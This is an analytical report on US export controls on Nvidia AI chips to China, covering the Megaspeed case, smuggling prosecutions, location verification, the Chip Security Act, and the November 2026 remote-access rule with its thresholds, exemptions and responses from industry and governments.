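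3. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people.

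Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly in May 2025 that the company had seen no evidence of chip diversion (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). That same month, investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. In October, Nvidia told the New York Times that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud operating within the rules. By then it had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months, though this may have been a precaution rather than a sign that it believed Megaspeed was guilty.

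BIS relies heavily on sellers to vet their customers, and large numbers of chips have still reached China. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority," a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

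Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on November 23. The board said it was confident, based on advice from senior US officials, that he posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). The board is continuing its own investigation, independent directors will oversee export controls, and a new compliance chief will report to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). A week after the reinstatement, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control program, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.

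Hours after Huang's return, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

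The listing came 17 months after Nvidia refused to sell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, while President Trump said Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. This suggests BIS had a political reason to wait as well as an investigation to finish.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that often extends such listings to foreign-made products. BIS rejected this reading, probably correctly, because its rules already cover AI chips made anywhere in the world. The listing does not reveal where Megaspeed's existing chips are. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company, which denies wrongdoing, has hired an American law firm to lead a census of them.

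### Prosecutions and purchase records

Court cases give firmer evidence of smuggling than estimates do, especially when defendants admit it. In December 2025, one defendant in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Authorities charged two others in the case, which involved at least $160 million in actual or attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described the case in a 2026 report.

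In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. No verdict has been reported. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the 2,400-chip order described by Grunewald and Fist, that would be about 50,000 chips. If prosecutors prove the allegation, this one scheme will have moved more than a third as many chips as Grunewald and Fist estimated for all of 2024. That would make the low end of their range look doubtful, though some of the diversion may have happened outside 2024.

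Some of the chips may have reached DeepSeek, a leading AI developer. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. A senior administration official later told Reuters that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. A cluster of that size would have more processing power than the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia has said that illicit trade would burden its business, partly because data center products need support, but a skilled developer may manage without that support.

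Chinese purchasing records show smaller transactions. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In that period, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The sellers were often regional companies with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

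In one record, a state-owned telecommunications institute contracted to buy four A100s. This proves that the institute could buy restricted chips inside China, but not that anyone had recently smuggled them in, because they may have been old stock from before the October 2022 controls. In another record, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s but had not yet awarded the contract. The records are better evidence of a domestic resale market than of the scale of smuggling.

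### Why enforcement is hard

BIS has few people and little money for this work. In 2024, when its total budget was about $191 million, it spent about $55 million on export enforcement. Nvidia's data center business took in nearly that much in an average hour in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. In May 2024 it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff.

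The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million for fiscal 2026. Larger fines could cover the increase. Grunewald and Fist think several of the known 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, and BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei. But fines go to the federal government as a whole, so BIS still needs Congress to fund more investigators.

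The law also gives companies a reason not to examine their customers too closely. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only over willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that low statutory limits on penalties also weaken the incentive to investigate customers. Nvidia and the large server makers have far more to lose than a small distributor, but they may never deal with the final buyer.

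Chips often pass through several resellers, and smugglers can buy small batches from different companies and combine them in China. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling probably begins after distributors have sold the chips. They suggest that companies report to BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled AI products change owner or location in a transaction involving a foreign party or place. BIS could then search for chips that had changed owners several times in a short period. BIS will also learn more about buyers through the license requirements it introduced in November 2026 for five countries with a high risk of diversion.

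Trade statistics are a poor substitute for records of individual chips. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's AI industry seemed to need. But Nvidia's accounts show that customers use Singapore as a billing center and that most of the chips they buy there are shipped elsewhere. The figure may justify a closer look at those customers, but it is weak evidence of how many chips went to China.

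Physical inspections have a similar weakness, because a chip's owner can move it after the inspector's visit. BIS also needs foreign governments' cooperation to inspect chips abroad, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what it can investigate in China. Grunewald and Fist therefore want Congress to reward insiders for reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information produces. A worker at a distributor could know that an order was suspicious months before an inspector in another country had any reason to visit.

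### How location verification works

A more automatic approach is the timing check that BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which is meant to stop another machine from answering in its place.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is

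distance in kilometers = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds from a chip in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the landmark. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or mainland China.

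A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be in China or in Johor on a congested network. Landmarks therefore need good connections and need to be fairly near the data centers they check. A chip that does not reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected for security reasons. If hundreds of chips from one distributor stopped replying in the same month, investigators could start with that distributor.

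Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware. But the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install the update. Grunewald and Fist therefore suggest letting foreign companies import chips only if they regularly prove where the chips are. A company that stopped providing proof could then lose access to new chips.

Location verification could make smuggled chips easier to detect, but it does not by itself stop them from working. It also does not show who is using a chip. The result for an H100 in Johor is the same whether a Malaysian university or ByteDance rents it, so a rule on remote access still depends on cloud providers checking their customers.

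### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if the verification stopped showing that a chip was outside the restricted countries.

A House committee approved a looser version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether chips have been diverted. The mechanism could be location verification, but Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it could also be periodic inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back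 in time.

The one-year deadline matters because, at the recent rate of growth, most of the world's AI compute a year from now will come from chips installed during that year. Unless Nvidia adds location verification before the deadline, those chips could all ship without it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, disputes this, saying Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Since December 2025, it has offered customers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors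 chips across data centers and can indicate which country they are in. This supports Foster on basic feasibility, but the tool helps willing customers manage their chips, so it does not have to withstand owners who try to falsify their location.

In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, raised a different objection, arguing that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way to attack chips and would damage trust in American technology. Grunewald and Fist's proposal contains neither. It would let an owner prove a chip's rough location without giving Nvidia or BIS access to other data or a way to turn the chip off. But the bill is broader than their proposal, so the security risk depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses and how well Nvidia builds it.

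Buyers may worry about tracking even if the mechanism is secure. They could prefer a supplier whose chips are not tracked, although few can find an equally good one during a shortage.

Congressional negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill released on December 8, 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill. Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

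## The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad. A supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will provide large amounts of compute to such companies. The rule also requires licenses for most AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on November 19.

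The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Commerce Department had earlier shelved several drafts of its own, so the White House may have lost patience with the department. BIS still has to interpret the text and decide on applications.

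The Commerce Department issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, a procedure Oracle objected to when BIS used it for the Diffusion Rule. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip advance notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

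### How a chip license reaches a rental contract

BIS decided in 2009 that a company renting out computing capacity is not exporting anything. The new rule narrows that position considerably but does not overturn it, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS still licenses the chips rather than the rental, but the license now depends on whom the data center will serve.

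The new provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or computers containing them, when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. Indirect access counts, as does computing that someone else does for a covered company.

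The restriction depends on where the customer is based, and the data center can be in any foreign country. The text covers data centers "wherever located", although CyberScoop describes the restriction as covering those in embargoed countries. Data centers in the United States are a separate problem, because delivering chips to them is not an export.

In the Jakarta contract, the American server maker Aivres knew before it shipped the racks that INF Tech would use them. That knowledge had no legal consequence in 2025, but under section 744.24 Aivres would have needed a license because of it.

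A supplier can know only what the parties plan at the time of shipment, so BIS also applied the requirement to later changes by treating a change of use as an in-country transfer. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 2,000 B200s to serve a local bank, and the bank cancels. The cloud company can rent 300 of the chips to a game developer in Shanghai without a license, because their combined TPP is 10.8 million. If the developer asks for 40 more, the total rises to 12.24 million and the cloud company needs a license, even though none of the chips will move.

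This duty applies to whichever company has the chips at the time. Morrison Foerster notes that the company need not have taken part in the original export, so the buyer of a secondhand data center takes on the duty too.

BIS also removed the de minimis allowance, which often exempts foreign-made products from the EAR if controlled American content makes up only a small part of their value. So a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the license by building the chips into a larger system with its own power and cooling equipment.

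### What 12 million TPP allows

The table shows how many chips a data center can rent to Chinese companies before it exceeds the threshold, based on the TPP figures given earlier.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that stays within 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 54,000 | 222 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 racks |
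| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4,320,000 | 2 racks |

These amounts are tiny compared with the contracts that journalists documented in 2025 and 2026. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times the threshold, Datasection's 15,000 chips are at least 45 times the threshold, and the 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned for ByteDance are 108 times the threshold. The purchases Reuters found in Chinese tenders are mostly much smaller. Among them, only the University of Science and Technology of China's tender for 4,000 A100s is clearly above the threshold, at about 20 million TPP.

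A Chinese developer could still do useful work below the threshold. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about four months to do the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. The threshold therefore allows university research, adapting existing models and even a slow repeat of V3, but not training a model that competes with the best of 2026.

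Because TPP uses a chip's highest score at any precision, the threshold is stricter for some chips than for others. The B300 scores 54,000 only because of its speed at 4 bits. At 8 bits, which developers use more for training, it is about as fast as a B200. A customer training at 8 bits therefore gets about a third less computing power from 222 B300s than from 333 B200s.

TPP also measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, not for how long. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for five years does not.

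This crudeness makes the rule practical for cloud companies to apply. Section 744.24 mostly requires them to count chips and know who their customers are, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have required them to find out what their biggest customers were training.

### Splitting a contract

BIS applies the threshold to "linked data centers" as well as single ones, to keep companies from avoiding the limit by splitting a large contract among sites. According to Morrison Foerster, sites count as linked if their network lets them pool hardware, divide up work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. If a company rents Tencent 500 H100s in Osaka and 500 in Sydney and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a license. If the sites operate separately, each provides 7.9 million TPP and stays below the limit.

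A customer can also rent from several unrelated providers. Ten of them could each rent 750 H100s to a Chinese developer, for a total of 7,500. The developer would have trouble training one large model on these chips, because the links between cities are too slow. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can answer different users. BIS wrote the rule to limit both training and running advanced models, but the rule will probably limit training more effectively.

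No single provider would see the whole arrangement. Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 that cloud companies use cryptography to identify the customers they share, which could expose the arrangement. It is also unclear what a provider has to know about links the customer sets up itself.

It is also unclear whether compute provided to different companies is added together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its introduction to compute provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what a data center provides to all such companies together. Two unrelated Chinese startups renting 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only on the second reading. A careful provider will add them up until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how compute is added up to be key issues for public comments, and suggests that companies with several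 sites consider keeping their compute for Chinese customers separate.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba stand to gain most from the exemption, since video feeds and online shopping are central to their businesses. They are also among the Chinese companies that have rented the most chips for training.

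Unlike the chip count, this exemption depends on what the chips are used for. A provider can look up how many B200s ByteDance is renting, but it cannot easily tell whether ByteDance is using them to rank videos or to train a language model. The same chips can do both, and confidential computing can hide the work from the provider altogether. Often the provider will have little more to rely on than a contract clause and the customer's word. The two uses also overlap, because a company can build a recommender on top of a language model that has many other uses.

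Even honest use of the exemption would help a Chinese developer. If ByteDance moved recommendation work from its data centers in China to exempt chips in Malaysia, it could use the freed chips in China to train models. How much this matters depends on how many chips suitable for training it now uses for recommendations, which ByteDance does not disclose.

### Licenses and the 90-day deadline

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is milder than its policy for Chinese companies' own data centers abroad, where it presumes denial. Aolani could in principle get a license to serve ByteDance, while ByteDance should expect a refusal if it orders the same chips for itself. The difference fits Egan and Heim's preference for rentals over exports. BIS could attach conditions to a license, such as the monitoring that G42 accepted.

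Applicants can infer little about their chances from case-by-case review, however. BIS writes that the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so a provider that wants a license to let them do so probably has a poor chance of getting one.

Data centers that were over the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, an operator without a license risks losing future chip deliveries, but there is no mention of a fine for using the chips it already has. BIS may have been cautious because those chips left the United States or Taiwan before the requirement existed.

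The threat of losing access to new chips matters more to operators that plan to expand. Datasection eventually wants to run more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, so being cut off would ruin its business. A company with one data center and a single Chinese tenant on a seven-year lease might prefer to keep collecting rent and never expand. It would eventually struggle to replace broken chips, but it might have earned back its investment by then.

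The operator must also have received the license by the deadline, not just applied for it. BIS has a small staff and will accept comments on the rule until four weeks before that date. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

### Licenses for five more countries

The other new license requirement depends on where the chips are going. Malaysian and Singaporean companies could previously import H100s without a license unless they had a Chinese parent. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if every customer is local. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary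 of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license for the destination, but they remain subject to section 744.24. Oracle, for example, can import chips into Johor for Malaysian customers without a license, but a supplier needs one if it knows Oracle will use the chips to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP. The supplier has to report transactions made under the exemption, and Stan says it must do so monthly.

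| Who runs the data center, and where | Serves only local customers | Also provides over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Malaysia | No license, but reports | License |
| Malaysian cloud in Malaysia | License | License |
| Japanese cloud in Malaysia | License | License |
| Japanese cloud in Japan | No license | License |
| Chinese cloud in Malaysia | License, normally refused | License, normally refused |

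The exemption gives American clouds an advantage in the five countries. Suppose Amazon and a Malaysian company each order 5,000 B200s for neighboring data centers in Johor, both to serve Malaysian businesses. Amazon can receive its chips as soon as Nvidia can supply them. The Malaysian company first has to wait for BIS, and Nvidia may supply other customers in the meantime.

In the data center that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, a three-month delay cost $178 million. The Malaysian company's 5,000 chips would need roughly a tenth as much power, so a three-month wait for a license might cost the company around $18 million if its finances were similar. Banks will also be less willing to lend against chips that might not arrive.

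The November rule is more favorable to hyperscalers in Malaysia than the Diffusion Rule was, even though critics called the Diffusion Rule a gift to them. The Diffusion Rule would have let an American company place at most 7 percent of its compute in Malaysia, and would have let a Malaysian company buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license. The November rule sets no limit for the American company and does not guarantee the Malaysian company any quantity. It also treats a Japanese or French cloud provider in Malaysia like a local one, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let companies from allied countries apply for the same universal status as American ones.

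BIS has a security reason to prefer American operators. American courts and inspectors can reach them, and a large operator has too much to lose to risk its supply of chips for one customer. But an American headquarters is a weak guarantee of compliance. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro, a California company, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, and a Texas company pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper. Those cases involved hardware sellers, though, and a cloud company that keeps its chips in its own building is easier to inspect.

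The exemption also gives foreign clouds a reason to find American owners, as G42 in the Emirates has considered doing. That would bring more of the world's compute under American authority, and the rule would look to the Malaysian government much like an attempt to take over its industry.

### What suppliers have to know about customers

Section 744.24 applies only to parties with "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Knowledge would be easy to show for Aivres, because it had introduced the customer to the buyer. It would be harder to show for Nvidia if a new cloud company in Thailand ordered 5,000 B200s before it had any customers, because Nvidia cannot know who will rent the chips. But if the company's business plan assumes Chinese demand, or its only investor is a supplier of ByteDance, an investigator could later argue that Nvidia was aware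 that Chinese customers would very probably rent them.

If Nvidia had no such warning, responsibility passes to the cloud company when it signs a Chinese customer. The company that knows how the chips will be used then has to apply, which is a strength of the design. But that company may be a small one abroad that BIS has never dealt with.

BIS requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, so that companies can't protect themselves by not asking. This search is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

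Ownership is easy to trace for a company like Volvo, whose Chinese parent is well known. A data center that rents Volvo 800 H100s to develop safer cars would be over the limit. Datasection's contract is harder to trace because its direct customer was NauNau Japan, but the compute went to Tencent. The rule covers that arrangement because indirect access counts and because Datasection knew that a very large cloud company was behind NauNau.

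A startup can be much harder to classify. Its founders might move the headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore, keep most of the engineers in China and hold the shares personally, so that no parent company exists. A cloud provider would have to decide where such a company is really based, and BIS can hardly expect a neocloud to do that quickly. BIS has far more power to demand documents than any cloud provider, yet in November 2026 it was still investigating Megaspeed's ownership, more than two years after it first became suspicious.

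### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule's text also contains "significant but contestable assertions" by BIS about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. If those projects broke the law when they began, their owners and suppliers could face penalties in addition to the new license requirement.

BIS could argue that some cloud arrangements already required a license. The 2009 opinion made an exception for services that an American provider knew would directly assist certain weapons programs. In May 2025, BIS also warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a license if the supplier knew a Chinese customer would train models on them for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If one Chinese company uses an entire data center for years, an official might say that the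 company is the real recipient of the chips, and that supplying it has required a license since November 2023.

The last argument would cover many commercial contracts, and the evidence against it is strong. Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a license. US authorities confirmed in 2026 that Aolani's arrangement with ByteDance complied with the rules. BIS now describes section 744.24 as a new control and a "logical extension" of the old ones, which suggests that the old controls did not already include the prohibition.

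Officials had a similar dispute earlier in the year. At the end of May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers needed a license to sell AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole to close. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left it unclear which of its provisions still applied, including some that restated older guidance.

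The claim about the past may also discourage operators from applying for a license by the February deadline, because applying means telling BIS about an existing service that it might regard as a violation. A large company will ask its lawyers how to disclose the service, but a small one with a Chinese tenant may decide to keep quiet.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the Commerce Department disavowed it. It removed the worldwide license requirement and several exceptions that depended on it. Suppliers now need a license for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as they did after October 2023, and for the five newly added countries. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Without that scope, section 744.24 could not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

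BIS also removed model weights from the list of controlled items, so the new rule controls access to the chips but not the models customers train on them. A Chinese developer that finishes a training run in Johor before February can download the model and keep it.

The rule also covers chip manufacturing. Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data center chips. BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a place where AI chips need a license. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips might have found it easier to have a foreign factory make chips of its own design.

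### Reactions in Congress and Southeast Asia

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, called the rule an important step toward closing export control loopholes that China had been exploiting for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His account fits poorly with the view that the rentals were illegal all along, since a loophole is something the law permits. It also conflicts with Jensen Huang's description of remote access as a deliberate feature of the earlier policy.

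BIS will need foreign governments' help, and those that do not give it risk penalties under the rule. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict those countries' exports to the United States, impose new license requirements for chips or lower their status in the export control system. It can also blacklist the companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. The summary of the rule does not define "tolerate", so a government could do its best to prevent evasion and still not know whether it will be penalized.

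Singapore's first response was cautious. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing the scope of the controls with US authorities (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). A government spokesperson said Singapore did not condone companies that use their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, was seeking "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions*).

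Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state, praised Singapore's cooperation on export rules and said it could shape the standard for trusted AI data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). The United States was treating Singapore as a model while listing it among five countries with a high risk of diversion. These positions are compatible, because a country with strict laws can still have many trading companies that resell chips. But the praise suggests that Singapore may be able to negotiate easier terms, as the Emirates did.

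Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He was also asking Washington to clarify the license requirements and how they apply to data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had an official explanation (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

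Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, telling parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the condition as requiring American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The main provisions of the November rule contain no such requirement. The rule restricts AI chips entering Malaysia and treats American companies more leniently than others. Anwar may have been thinking of a different part of the trade negotiations.

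His government cannot exempt anyone in any case, because a Malaysian or Chinese company that wants Nvidia chips needs a supplier with an American license, whatever Malaysian law allows. Malaysia can decide how hard to look for violations, but Johari told the same parliament that it lacked the information to look for them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because his officials had no proper records of them. BIS will now collect many of those names through license applications and suppliers' reports, and could share them with Malaysia if it trusts the government to act on them.

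## How sellers, cloud firms and renters responded, November to December 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and comparing the weeks before and after gives a rough test of a rule on renting. The rule's effect is hard to isolate because Nvidia had started limiting Chinese renters on its own about two weeks earlier, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned within the same month. Much of the evidence also comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

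### Nvidia's limit and the rush to reserve chips

By November 3, Nvidia was telling cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their services had to go to customers unconnected to China. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Nvidia's sales teams and regional offices communicated the condition orally, without issuing a document. The condition applied to customers everywhere, not just in Asia.

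Accounts of this unwritten limit differ over what the percentage measures. ServerNews describes it as a share of services. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, and *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a share of the number of chips. If a cloud firm's Chinese customers rented 45 percent of its chips but chose the most expensive ones, the firm could meet the limit on chips and break the limit on revenue.

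On November 12, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared that a scandal involving Huang would lead Washington to restrict remote access. The report relies on three unnamed people, who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve capacity, that other companies had contacted data center operators, and that smaller AI labs were considering doing the same. They did not describe any signed contracts, so it is unclear how much extra capacity anyone reserved.

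Chinese companies had other reasons to book early. Rental prices had been rising for a year, which encourages any customer to do so. Nvidia's limit also left Chinese companies competing for less than half of each cloud's capacity. Those that signed contracts gained little certainty, because the rule also covers existing arrangements.

### Beijing's threat

Two Chinese ministries objected on November 17, the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions typical economic coercion and promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither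 ministry said what the measures would be.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Beijing therefore had a reason to keep its options open. On November 26, Stan still described the countermeasures only as a threat.

Beijing has retaliated effectively before. According to SemiAnalysis' *huawei ascend production ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets. But Beijing may also see some benefit in the new rule, since it pushes Chinese developers toward the domestic chips the government has been promoting.

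### Chips and data centers in search of customers

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was still studying the rule. She expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply.

Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers in those countries that they could not ship servers already on order. The new license requirement for those countries probably explains the halt, since it applies regardless of who the customer is. The halt therefore does not show that sellers had turned against Chinese renters in particular.

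By November 25, sellers were offering thousands of B300s for resale. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays this from CNBC, which spoke to three people. Only Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, is named. He and one of the unnamed people said the rule directly caused the surge in chips for sale, and one seller had told GPU Mart the same. Both unnamed people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies.

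A marketplace benefits from publicity about how much it has to sell, and several brokers may be advertising the same chips. Some owners may also have been selling because of Nvidia's earlier limit or because a loan had fallen through. Even 5,000 B300s would be only about a seventh of the number of chips Aolani planned to install for ByteDance.

Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds serving Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". He declined to name any buyers or sellers. Liquid Compute, a New York startup, is building an exchange for AI computing capacity and would earn money from such trades.

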